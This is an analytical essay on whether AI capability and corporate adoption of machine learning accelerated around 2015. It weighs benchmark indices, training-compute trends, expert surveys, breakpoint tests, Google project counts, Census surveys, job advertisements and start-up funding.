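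A combined measure could show whether the separate jumps on individual tasks, which came at different dates, add up to a faster pace for AI as a whole. But combining tasks requires choosing how much weight to give better translation relative to fewer mislabelled photographs, and the available measures use quite different methods to set those weights.

### An index of thousands of benchmarks

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) presents the broadest index of this kind. Its data come from Papers With Code, an online database of published results, and cover 8,858 pairs of a task and a data set, such as English-to-German translation on the 2016 WMT test. Most pairs have very few results, and only 1,106 have ten or more.

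The index moves when somebody beats the best earlier score on one of these benchmarks. For each day, Douglas and Verstyuk calculate

step = average improvement × (benchmarks improved that day / benchmarks added in the past year)

The average gives more weight to benchmarks with many earlier results, so a record on a popular test counts for more than one on a little-used test. Douglas and Verstyuk calculate the index by multiplying together 1 + step for every day. They report its logarithm, scaled to equal 1 in 2009, when the database reached 50 benchmarks.

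They compared the index with other outputs, including counts of AI papers and patents, and found roughly constant exponential growth over long periods. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The benchmark measures, which cover a shorter time, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years (26 to 32 percent growth a year). From 2012, patents grew as fast as the benchmark measures.

The index is less informative about 2012 to 2017 than its size suggests, because Douglas and Verstyuk publish it as a chart without yearly values and describe no break in those years. They say that benchmark performance and patents have grown more quickly recently, but the only starting date they give is 2012, for patents. That is three years too early to support Clark's article, and patent counts also depend on how much companies want to protect their inventions.

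A smooth index could also miss a real change. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters" of the 1970s and of the late 1980s and 1990s don't stand out in their framework, so a moderate change of pace over two or three years might not stand out either.

The index is harder to interpret because of how it treats new tasks. Douglas and Verstyuk want it to count the arrival of new benchmarks as progress, as well as better scores on old ones. This is reasonable because accuracy can't go above 100 percent, so scores on a fixed set of tests would eventually stop rising even if AI kept improving. Scores on a new test usually start low, which leaves room for large gains.

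But new benchmarks also increase the formula's denominator. Suppose researchers improve the scores on three benchmarks by an average of 10 percent in one day. If the database gained 500 benchmarks over the past year, these results add 0.0006 to the index, but if it gained 1,000, they add only 0.0003. A wave of new tests therefore slows the index at first and speeds it up later, once researchers start beating the early scores. The formula also leaves unclear how to treat the first result on a new benchmark, which has no earlier score for comparison.

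The index, too, depends on the choice of scale. It measures improvement as the proportional rise in accuracy for benchmarks scored by accuracy, and as the proportional fall in errors for those scored by errors. Microsoft's 2015 result cut the winning ImageNet error from 6.66 to 3.57 percent. That is a 46 percent fall in errors but only a 3.3 percent rise in accuracy, from 93.34 to 96.43 percent. The same result would move the index 14 times as far if ImageNet were scored by errors rather than by accuracy.

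### A wave of new tests

New benchmarks arrived much faster in these years. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same database to follow 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. In language, the creation of new benchmarks "strongly accelerated in 2015-2018", above all for question answering, extracting information, and classifying and summarizing texts. In vision, a first wave of benchmarks came around 2013 and 2014, and researchers created benchmarks for most of the remaining tasks between 2015 and 2019.

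This increase in tests is the clearest change around 2015 in any of the output data, but it is a change in what researchers measured. They may have added tests because systems had become good enough to try on new problems, or because more people had entered the field and wanted something to compete on.

Ott and colleagues describe improvements on language benchmarks as modest until 2018, with some clustering of large gains in 2018 and 2019. For vision, the patterns they mapped were too varied to support a simple account of pace.

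They also sorted the curves of best scores by shape, using 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks that had enough results.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

ImageNet is their example of continuous growth. More than a fifth of the curves, however, contain a burst that could pass for acceleration.

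The map can't give a rate of progress for the field. Ott and colleagues express each new record as a share of the total gain on its benchmark so far:

relative improvement = (new score − previous best) / (latest best − first score)

The improvements on each benchmark are scaled to add up to 1, however easy or hard the task was. This is a sensible way to show when each benchmark improved, but it hides how much. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, the minimum needed to see a change of pace.

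### Computing power

Data on the inputs to AI research are better, at least for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Where a paper didn't report the figure, they calculated it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of processors and the hours they ran. They think most estimates are right to within a factor of two, an error that matters little because training compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

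"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" concludes that training compute doubled every 18 months before 2010 and every 6 months afterwards. For the earlier period, its abstract gives 20 months and its fitted trend gives 21.3. With any of these figures, compute grew roughly 1.5 times a year before 2010 and about 4 times a year afterwards. The next table splits the later period at 2016.

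| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010–2016 | All | 20 | 5.3 months | 3.9 to 8.5 |
| 2016–2022 | Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 months | 4.4 to 7.9 |
| 2016–2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 months | 7.9 to 25.6 |

Training compute began growing faster around 2010, when researchers were turning to deep learning. Moving the start of the new trend to 2012 barely changes the result. For most systems, growth shows no clear further change in 2015 or 2016, since the difference between doubling times of 5.3 and 5.9 months is well within the uncertainty.

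A separate group of very large models did appear in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. They used ten to several hundred times as much computing as the existing trend predicted, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute them to large corporations with bigger budgets. Afterwards, the computing used for the largest models seems to have grown more slowly than for the others, although with 19 models that could be noise.

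This is the pattern a jump in spending would produce. The 26 systems that set a new record for training compute over the whole period show it even more plainly. Their training compute doubled every 7.2 months before 2016 and every 7.5 months afterward, with a discontinuity around September 2015. These figures exclude two later versions of AlphaGo, which were so large that including them makes growth after 2015 look even slower.

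Sevilla and colleagues divided the systems into two groups partly by judgement. They first picked the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff that reproduced their choice. They say the data allow other interpretations, though moving the cutoff changed the trends only slightly. Without the division, all systems from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017 fall on one line with a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI found with 15 systems. On that reading, computing grew especially fast in Clark's period and then slowed. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two trends because the single fast trend failed to predict what happened after 2017.

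The data set also includes only systems that were often cited, historically important or used by companies somewhere notable. Expensive projects attract attention, so the set probably contains too many of them. It also leaves out failed and preparatory training runs, which can use a lot of computing. These biases would distort a doubling time only if they changed over the years, which may have happened as companies took over the largest projects.

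### Better algorithms

Researchers were also learning to get more from each unit of computing. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured this by looking for the smallest amount of computing that later network designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They mostly trained public versions of those designs themselves.

By the end of the period, the best design needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Cheaper hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11, assuming that computing per dollar doubled every two years in line with Moore's law.

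The two gains multiply. If training compute grew fourfold each year and better methods made each unit of compute 1.7 times as effective each year, then a leading system's effective compute grew nearly sevenfold a year. This figure is rough, because a method that saves compute at AlexNet's modest level of accuracy may save more or less in leading systems.

Hernandez and Brown report one rate for the whole period, so their result shows that progress was fast but not whether it sped up. They found a similar halving time, 17 months, for the compute needed to reach the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network. In other areas, the compute needed fell faster, but over shorter periods. For instance, a 2017 translation system outperformed one from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute.

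Their measure also starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress that AlexNet itself represented. They suspect that the first appearance of a new capability usually involves more conceptual progress than later efficiency gains do. If so, efficiency trends will understate jumps and make the history of AI look smoother than it was.

### Why more computing need not mean faster progress

Cheaper computing and more plentiful data were among Clark's reasons for the good year of 2015, but even fast-growing inputs can produce steady improvement.

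Douglas and Verstyuk offer a simple model of the connection. Let *K* be the stock of computing, *L* the number of researchers, and *A* everything else that affects productivity. Then

output = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

The exponents come from data on the American research and development industry, not from a fit to the history of AI. Employees in that industry receive about 80 percent of the value it produces. Under standard economic theory, if markets are competitive, that share is the exponent for labour, 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the exponent for capital, which here means computers.

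An exponent of 0.2 means that doubling computing power raises output by only 15 percent, since 2^0.2 is 1.15. If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output takes ten years to double. That matches the growth of papers and patents surprisingly well for such a simple model.

In terms of growth rates, the model becomes

growth of output = growth of *A* + 0.2 × growth of *K* + 0.8 × growth of *L*

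If computing grows at a constant rate, even fourfold a year, its contribution to output growth is also constant and progress is steady. For most systems, the growth rate of computing rose around 2010, not around 2015.

By contrast, a one-time increase in computing causes a single jump in the model, after which growth continues at the old rate. If a company suddenly uses a hundred times as much computing as before, the model predicts that its output will rise by a factor of 2.5, equal to between three and four years of progress at the index's pace. The large-scale models of late 2015 fit this pattern, at least in their inputs.

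Faster growth in computing alone doesn't show that progress accelerated, because growth in the workforce can slow at the same time. Since labour has four times the weight of computing, a fall of one percentage point in the growth of the workforce cancels a rise of four points in the growth of computing. Douglas and Verstyuk find that the number of American computer scientists and systems analysts has grown substantially more slowly since 2000, though this is a poor guide to the number of deep-learning researchers, which surely rose.

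Experiments that train the same kind of model with different amounts of computing give similar results. They usually find that errors shrink in proportion to computing raised to a small power, which Douglas and Verstyuk put at 0.05 to 0.15 for a wide range of models. With an exponent of 0.1, four times as much computing cuts errors by 13 percent. The winning error on ImageNet fell by about a third a year, so better methods probably produced most of that progress, if exponents measured largely on later models also apply to earlier ones. Many of these relationships also include a minimum error that no amount of computing can remove. As a system approaches that minimum, each fourfold increase in computing cuts its error by a smaller percentage.

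The model does support an acceleration at an earlier date. If all the computing available to AI researchers grew like the training compute of milestone systems, the faster growth from around 2010 should have shortened the doubling time of output from about 7.5 years to 2.5, close to what the benchmark index shows. Douglas and Verstyuk note that using this faster growth would bring their model closer to most of the measures.

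Nvidia's revenue is separate evidence that AI's share of computing rose. The company makes most of the graphics processors used in deep learning, and its revenue was equal to 1 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3 percent in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. Those dates are too far apart to show whether the pace changed around 2015.

### What researchers thought in 2016

The survey evidence fits Dean's remark better. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning. Dean attended NIPS that year, in Montreal. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

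When asked whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their career, 67 percent of respondents said the second half and 10 percent the first. This suggests that Mallah was describing a common opinion when he wrote that people in the field acknowledged an acceleration.

The median career was six years. For someone who started in 2010, the question compares a first half from roughly 2010 to 2013 with a second half from 2013 to 2016. On ImageNet, the winning error fell by 58 percent from the 2010 contest to the 2013 one and by 70 percent over the next two years, so progress was proportionally faster in the second period. But the first period includes 2011, before deep learning had reached the contest. A researcher could therefore truthfully answer "the second half" even if the pace had risen only once, around 2012, and then stayed the same.

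The periods being compared also differ from person to person. Someone with a 20-year career was comparing the decade before 2006 with the decade after it. The combined answers show that progress seemed faster later on, but not when the change occurred.

The question, as Grace and colleagues report it, also did not specify a scale. Some respondents may have thought of error rates and others of new applications, the number of papers or the excitement at conferences. People new to a field may also notice more progress in their later years because they understand more of it. The respondents had written successful papers in a booming area and had good reasons to believe the boom was real.

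The survey had a response rate of 21 percent, and the people who answered might have had unusual views. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the topic out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a sample of those who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This makes a large bias less likely, but respondents' opinions about progress could still have differed from those of non-respondents. Each person received a random subset of the questions, so fewer than 352 may have answered this one.

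However, the same paper cites the regularity of long-run progress in computer vision, games and some kinds of problem solving as evidence that experts can forecast AI at all. Experts who think recent progress has been unusually fast may be right, but they may also be comparing vivid recent results with older ones that no longer seem impressive.

### How researchers test for acceleration now

Recent work has replaced impressions with explicit tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, place models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model *m* has a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *a*_b. The predicted score is

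score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A much weaker model scores near 0 and a much stronger one near 100. The slope controls how quickly scores climb in between.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, here 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. If models A and B share one benchmark and B and C share another, A and C can be compared through B. The fit doesn't use dates, so no trend over time is built into the method.

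The formula still involves a choice of scale. With a single benchmark, capability is the logarithm of the ratio of score to error, apart from a scaling factor and an added constant. When errors are small, this is nearly the same as log error. Ho and colleagues therefore measure progress much as a plot of ImageNet's log errors does, but they combine many benchmarks.

The test for acceleration takes the models that were the most capable at their release and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. A computer selects the date of the breakpoint. If the second line is at least twice as steep as the first, the result counts as an acceleration.

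In the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, about 1.95 times as fast and just short of the threshold of 2. A separate measure, based on how long people need for the tasks that AI systems can complete, had shown a similar change in 2024, when its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Ho and colleagues suggest that progress sped up because of the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

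They also tested their procedure on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. A high rate makes sense because the procedure can place the break wherever the slopes differ most. The breakpoint test alone wouldn't be enough to support the finding for 2024, which is more credible because it matches another measure.

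A stricter definition comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Their purpose is to say when AI systems have sped up AI research so much that companies should take extra precautions. They propose that a trend break has occurred when progress is at least five times as fast as the baseline for at least three months:

(*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁) ≥ 5 *r*₀

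Here *C*ₙ and *C*ₙ₋₁ are the scores of a company's newest leading model and an earlier one on Epoch AI's capability index, *t*ₙ and *t*ₙ₋₁ are their release dates, and *r*₀ is the baseline rate. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024, because a steady acceleration would keep raising a moving baseline and might never count as a break.

Anterola and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 as their worked example. It scored 161, against 145 for a model the company had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the company's earlier baseline of about 16. This increase would be a clear acceleration by the standard used for 2024, but Anterola and colleagues count it as below their threshold.

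Their rule can be applied to the logarithms of ImageNet error rates. AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was about five times the previous year's, so it would just qualify, with only one earlier step as a baseline. For 2015, the natural baseline is the rate of improvement from AlexNet to the 2014 contest. Microsoft's result in December 2015 continued at 0.97 times that rate, almost exactly on trend.

Such a test is much harder to apply to the whole field in 2015, because the systems of the time each did one job. A network trained to label photographs couldn't transcribe a telephone call, and AlphaGo couldn't do either. Ho and colleagues exclude any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which would remove most of the systems in Clark's article.

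Relaxing the rule wouldn't help. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by a positive number and divide the slopes by it. For modern models, fixing one benchmark's difficulty and slope sets the scale for all the others, because models tested on more than one benchmark link them together. In 2015, photographs, speech, translation and games would form separate groups with no models in common, and each group's scale could be shifted and stretched independently. We couldn't tell from the data whether a year's progress in speech was larger or smaller than a year's progress in Go.

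Researchers could probably run a version for computer vision alone, since they often tried the same network designs on several image collections. But they would have only about three years of deep-learning results before December 2015 to calculate a baseline from.

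## How far had companies adopted machine learning by 2015?

By 2015 a few large technology companies were using machine learning in many of their products, but most other firms weren't using it at all. In the earliest detailed official survey of American firms, which covers 2017, fewer than 6 percent used it. Adoption probably began to rise faster around 2015, since the share of job advertisements for people with AI skills started to climb more steeply at about that time. But adoption can speed up even if the technology isn't improving any faster.

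### Google's project count

The best-known adoption figure is for Google and comes from Clark's article. It usually appears as "more than 2,700" projects, as in Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence, which cites Clark. A reposted copy of his article gives only "thousands of projects". The two figures are compatible, but neither comes with a definition of a project.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's deep-learning team, Google Brain, gave the likely definition in his talks. *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*, his slide deck from soon after November 2015, charts the growing use of deep learning at Google by the "# of directories containing model description files". A directory is a folder, and a model description file sets out a neural network's structure. The axes are labelled "Time" and "Unique Project Directories", and the slide's text has no numbers for either.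 Clark's figure probably comes from the same data.

The count almost certainly covers experiments as well as products, since the slide lists drug discovery and robotics research alongside Gmail, Maps and YouTube. It also seems to include every directory that existed at each date, so an abandoned experiment would stay in the count until somebody deleted its files. If teams started 200 directories every quarter and deleted none, the total would rise by 800 a year even though the pace of new work stayed the same.

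A change of software may also have inflated the chart's total. Dean explained in a 2017 talk, *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, that the chart includes files from Brain's first training system and, from about 2015, from its replacement, TensorFlow. A team that rebuilt an old model in a new directory could have added to the total without starting anything new. It's unclear how often this happened, but any such rebuilding would have begun in the year Clark was describing.

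Other counts from 2015 and 2016 are far lower. The abstract of Dean's (2015) talk, *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning*, contains one, and *TensorFlow* (2016), Google's white paper on its new software, contains another. A director in Google's business-software division gave a third, reported in Information Age's *Google is applying machine learning to more than 100 projects*. A company spokesperson gave a fourth to Parloff (2016) for the Fortune feature *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*. Two months later, Vanian (2016) repeated that number with a different meaning in another Fortune article, *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future*.

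| Date | Source | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Dean | Dozens | Groups that had trained models with Brain's software |
| December 2015 | Clark | Thousands | Projects using deep learning |
| March 2016 | *TensorFlow* | More than 50 | Teams that had put deep networks into products with Brain's first system |
| Spring 2016 | Information Age | Over 100 | Projects applying "machine intelligence" |
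| September 2016 | Parloff | More than 1,000 | Deep-learning projects under way at Google |
| November 2016 | Vanian | Over 1,000 | Deep-learning projects created by Google Brain |

The project counts most likely measured different things. Otherwise, Google would have abandoned most of its projects by the spring of 2016 and then increased the remainder about tenfold by September. "Machine intelligence" should cover more than deep learning does, yet that count is the lowest of the four. The director may have meant products or large programmes, each of which could involve many models. With 2,700 directories and 50 teams, each team would have had 54 directories on average, which is plausible for engineers who try many versions of a model.

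Vanian took the figure of 1,000 projects from Parloff but credited them all to the Brain team. That is probably a mistake, because Dean said other teams had been picking up deep learning independently.

The starting point is just as uncertain. Parloff reports that Google had two deep-learning projects in 2012. Growth from two to 1,000 in four years is a factor of 500, or a doubling about every five months. But if the spokesperson had overlooked one project in 2012, the factor would be 333. Dean and Croak write in *A decade in deep learning, and what's next* that Google had used machine learning for about ten years before deep learning, so the starting count for machine learning in general would be much higher.

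A count of projects also gives a trial model the same weight as a change to Google's main business. RankBrain, a deep network that scores how well a web page matches a search, went into use in 2015. Dean called it the third most important of the hundreds of signals that rank Google's results. That one project probably affected more people than hundreds of experimental directories. But Google Brain did not begin rebuilding an entire consumer product until 2016, according to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016). In 2015 deep networks were still mostly components of products that relied mainly on other methods.

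Google's own use was growing fast, from the few product teams that Brain had started with to "dozens of groups" in early 2015. High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes how word of each success brought in more teams. To tell whether that growth sped up in 2015, we would need dated counts that use a single definition, and the published slides don't provide them.

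### Reports from suppliers and other companies

Clark's other evidence of adoption was the rise in data orders at CrowdFlower. Such orders are a sensible sign of activity because, as Parloff points out, almost every commercial deep-learning product of the time learned from labelled examples.

The orders don't measure the rate of adoption, though. They could have grown because more businesses started using machine learning, because existing customers wanted larger data sets, or because CrowdFlower won work from competitors and from companies' own staff. Larger data sets also bring diminishing returns, as in Baidu's speech experiments, so a customer could have ordered ten times as much data to make one product moderately better.

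The chip company Nvidia reported even faster growth. Its chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, told Fortune in January 2016 that two years earlier the company had been talking to only about 100 companies interested in deep learning, and that it was now working with more than 3,500. This is about a 35-fold increase, but the two figures may not be comparable, since one counts companies Nvidia was "talking to" and the other companies it was "working with". Even if all 3,500 had been American, they would have made up less than 0.1 percent of the roughly six million US firms with employees.

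Nvidia's sales are firmer evidence than its list of contacts, because customers had to pay. In August 2016 the company reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $151 million, more than double the figure a year earlier. Its chief financial officer attributed most of the growth to deep learning. But a few very large buyers could account for much of that growth.

Facebook published something closer to an adoption rate, at least for its own engineers. Dunn (2016) wrote in *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, a company blog post about Facebook's internal machine-learning platform, that more than a quarter of the engineering team was using it and had trained more than a million models. An engineer can train hundreds of models while working on one project, so the number of models doesn't show that Facebook used machine learning hundreds of times as much as Google. The share of engineers is more informative,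 but without an earlier figure it doesn't show how quickly use was growing.

Microsoft had put deep learning into its commercial speech products in 2011, a year before Google. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research told Parloff that by September 2016 the company's sales teams were using neural networks to choose which potential customers to contact next. IBM had added deep learning to almost all of the 30 services in its Watson system. Baidu said that customers had tripled their use of its speech interfaces in 18 months. Microsoft's sales teams were using the technology for an ordinary business task, whereas most of the other examples are products that technology companies were selling or giving away.

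People in the industry disagreed about when the change happened. Huang told Fortune that 2015 was "the big year". O'Reilly's *The New Artificial Intelligence Market*, a report on how American companies were adopting AI, dates the jump into mainstream industry to 2011 and 2012. A speaker quoted by the media-industry association MESA described a "significant ramp" over three years in the use of TensorFlow to build products at Google, most of which must have come after 2015. All three could be right about different stages of adoption. Suppliers and leading companies are the most likely to adopt early, so estimating an adoption rate requires data from a wider range of companies.

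### The first Census survey of AI use

The US Census Bureau asked about machine learning in its 2018 Annual Business Survey, which covered 2017. It sent the survey to 850,000 firms, enough to measure even a rare technology reasonably well. McElheran, Li, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) analyse the answers in *AI Adoption in America*.

Each firm reported how much it used various technologies in producing goods or services. It could answer that it didn't use a technology, was only testing it, or used it in some share of its production. McElheran and colleagues count a firm as an AI user if it used at least one of five technologies:

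- machine learning
- machine vision
- natural language processing
- voice recognition
- automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses and factories

Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of them. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18 percent. If firm *i* has *n*ᵢ employees, and *a*ᵢ is 1 for a user and 0 otherwise, the weighted rate is

Σᵢ *n*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σᵢ *n*ᵢ

The weighted rate is at least three times the ordinary one, so AI users were on average at least three times as large as the average firm. More than half of the companies with over 5,000 employees used at least one of the technologies.

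The 18 percent is the share of workers whose employer used AI somewhere in its business, and many of those workers would never have worked with it themselves. For example, the figure would include every cashier at a supermarket chain that used AI in only one warehouse.

The figure of 6 percent is probably an upper limit for 2015, since there is no sign that use was falling. Use of deep learning must have been lower still, because machine learning includes many older statistical methods, and a firm could also count toward the 6 percent by using dictation software or a warehouse vehicle that followed a fixed track.

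A later edition of the survey, covering 2016 to 2018, shows how much measured adoption depends on the wording of the question. It asked about artificial intelligence as a single category. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson, Beede and colleagues, 2022) reports that 3.2 percent of firms used it and that these firms employed 12.6 percent of workers. Both rates are well below those for 2017, although the periods overlap. One reason may be that managers who would tick a box for voice recognition don't think of it as artificial intelligence.

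Neither survey can show whether adoption was accelerating in 2015, because neither used the same question in the years before and after. They are mainly useful here for correcting the impression from company announcements that AI was widely used. When Fortune declared in January 2016 that AI had gone mainstream, at least nine in ten firms were probably not using it in any form the Census Bureau asked about.

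### Job advertisements

Job advertisements provide a longer series than the surveys. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo, 2022) used almost all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 onwards. The company Burning Glass gathered them from job boards and employers' websites, removed duplicates and recorded the skills each one listed.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues count a job advertisement as an AI vacancy if it asks for at least one skill from a fixed list. The list includes general terms such as machine learning and computer vision, methods such as random forests, and software such as Keras. For most of the analysis they exclude the information industry and professional and business services, whose firms often build AI to sell. The remaining vacancies therefore better indicate how much ordinary companies use AI.

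AI vacancies grew quickly from 2010, and the growth sped up markedly around 2015 and 2016. This is the best evidence that companies' adoption of AI accelerated at about the time Clark was writing, because the data cover several years on both sides of the change, use the same definition throughout, and don't depend on which firms had news to announce.

It still has weaknesses. Employers may have started writing "machine learning" in advertisements for jobs they had previously described as statistics or data mining. Some of the listed software also didn't exist in 2010. Keras, for instance, came out in 2015. These newer names probably have little effect, because an employer asking for Keras would usually mention machine learning too.

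Vacancies also measure hiring, which isn't quite the same as use. A company that hired five AI specialists every year and lost none would have a steadily growing AI staff but a flat number of vacancies. A rising number of vacancies means that the staff is growing by more each year, or that more people are leaving and need replacing. A firm that buys AI as a ready-made service might never post an AI vacancy.

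The AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, applied its own list of skills to the same company's data. Its 2019 report gives the AI share of American job advertisements as 0.26 percent in 2010 and 1.32 percent in October 2019. The share rose fivefold, or about 20 percent a year, but these two figures alone can't show when growth sped up.

The share then fell in 2020 for the first time in six years, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021). The number of AI jobs advertised fell from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020. This is a drop of 7.6 percent, though the report gives it as 8.2 percent. The pandemic makes 2020 a poor guide to the longer trend.

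### Start-up funding

Funding for AI start-ups also rose sharply, but from a low level. Parloff cites the research firm CB Insights, which counted 21 funding rounds for AI-focused start-ups in the second quarter of 2011 and 121 in the second quarter of 2016, an increase of 42 percent a year. Investors put more than $7.5 billion into such companies over those five years, including more than $6 billion since 2014. If "since 2014" means from the start of that year, average funding per quarter rose from roughly $140 million before 2014 to $600 million from then on.

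Those totals should be compared with venture capital overall, since investors were spending more on start-ups of every kind. According to the AI Index's 2018 report, venture capital for American AI start-ups grew by a factor of 4.5 from 2013 to 2017 (46 percent a year), while all venture capital grew by a factor of 2.08 (20 percent a year). AI's share of the money therefore slightly more than doubled in four years. Between January 2015 and January 2018 the number of active AI start-ups grew by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.3 for all start-ups.

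The first AI Index report, from 2017, found that yearly venture investment in American AI start-ups had grown sixfold since 2000, and the number of active start-ups fourteenfold. Sixfold growth in about 16 years is 12 percent a year, much slower than the 46 percent after 2013. This difference may come from the choice of starting year rather than from acceleration around 2015. The dot-com boom was at its height in 2000 and investment in almost everything was unusually high, which makes average growth since then look slow.

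Funding is also the measure that relabelling can distort most easily. Parloff reports that by 2016 venture capitalists were wary of start-ups without deep learning, although five years earlier they hadn't known what it was. Founders had good reason to call their companies AI companies. Even when the label was accurate, funding reflected what investors expected AI to earn later, and a company could raise millions before it had any customers.

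### Why recent surveys don't extend the series

The Census Bureau has asked about AI much more often since September 2023, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample contains about 1.2 million firms, which take turns answering every two weeks. The bureau first asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux, Buffington and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024. The bureau later broadened the question to the use of AI in any business function, and the rate on that question was 22 percent in July 2026.

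Combining these numbers with the earlier survey's would imply, oddly, that adoption fell from nearly 6 percent in 2017 to 3.7 percent in 2023, and then rose almost sixfold in less than three years.

| | 2017 | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | Fewer than 6% | 3.7% | 22% |
| Period covered | A year | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Technology | Any of five named ones | AI in general, with examples | AI in general |
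| Purpose | Producing goods or services | Producing goods or services | Any business function |

A firm that used machine vision once a quarter would count as a user in 2017, but usually not in 2023, when the use had to fall within a two-week window. A bakery that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot would count in 2026, but not necessarily in 2023, because it doesn't use the chatbot to make its bread. People's idea of AI has also changed. By 2026 most managers were probably thinking of a program that writes letters, which few could have had in mind in 2017.

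The change from 3.7 to 5.4 percent is safe to treat as growth because the question was the same. The 2017 and 2026 figures could not be reliably adjusted to one scale unless some firms had answered both versions of the question for the same period. The recent figures still give a rough idea of adoption in 2015. If only 3.7 percent of firms used AI in production during a two-week period in 2023, regular use can hardly have been common then.

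### How adoption and capability can diverge

Adoption can accelerate even when the technology improves at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose each firm starts using AI once it is good enough for that firm's purpose. Some firms need very little and some need a lot, but most are near the middle, so their requirements follow a bell curve. If *q* is the current capability, μ the average requirement and σ the spread of requirements, the share of firms using AI is

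Φ((*q* − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below a given point. The table uses invented numbers in which capability rises by half of σ every year.

| Year | Capability relative to the average requirement | Firms using AI | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5σ | 0.6% | – |
| 1 | −2.0σ | 2.3% | 1.7 |
| 2 | −1.5σ | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 3 | −1.0σ | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| 4 | −0.5σ | 30.9% | 15.0 |
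| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| 6 | 0.5σ | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.0σ | 84.1% | 15.0 |

Growth in the third column speeds up over the first five years and then slows down, even though capability rises by the same amount every year. Lower prices have a similar effect to rising capability, because a firm will accept a less capable system if it costs less. The cheaper computing and free software on Clark's list of causes would have had this effect.

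A company can also find new applications by reusing an existing model, without needing a better design. Dean described a network that Google had built to find text in its Street View photographs. The maps team later trained the same kind of network to find rooftops, for a service that estimates how much solar power a house could generate. Free software such as TensorFlow then let people outside Google do the same. By 2021 people had downloaded TensorFlow more than fifty million times, according to Dean (2022) in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*.

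Capability can also improve without much adoption. In the same invented model, a sudden jump from −4σ to −3σ equals two years' progress but raises the share of users only from 0.003 to 0.13 percent, a change that would barely show up in a survey of firms. AlphaGo was a real example, since few businesses had any use for a program that played Go.

A lack of trust can delay adoption. Google's search-ranking team hesitated to use a neural network because engineers wanted to know why a system had made a particular mistake. According to High Scalability, they accepted RankBrain after getting tools that made the network easier to inspect. Its launch date therefore depended partly on how easily engineers could inspect it, which accuracy tests don't measure.

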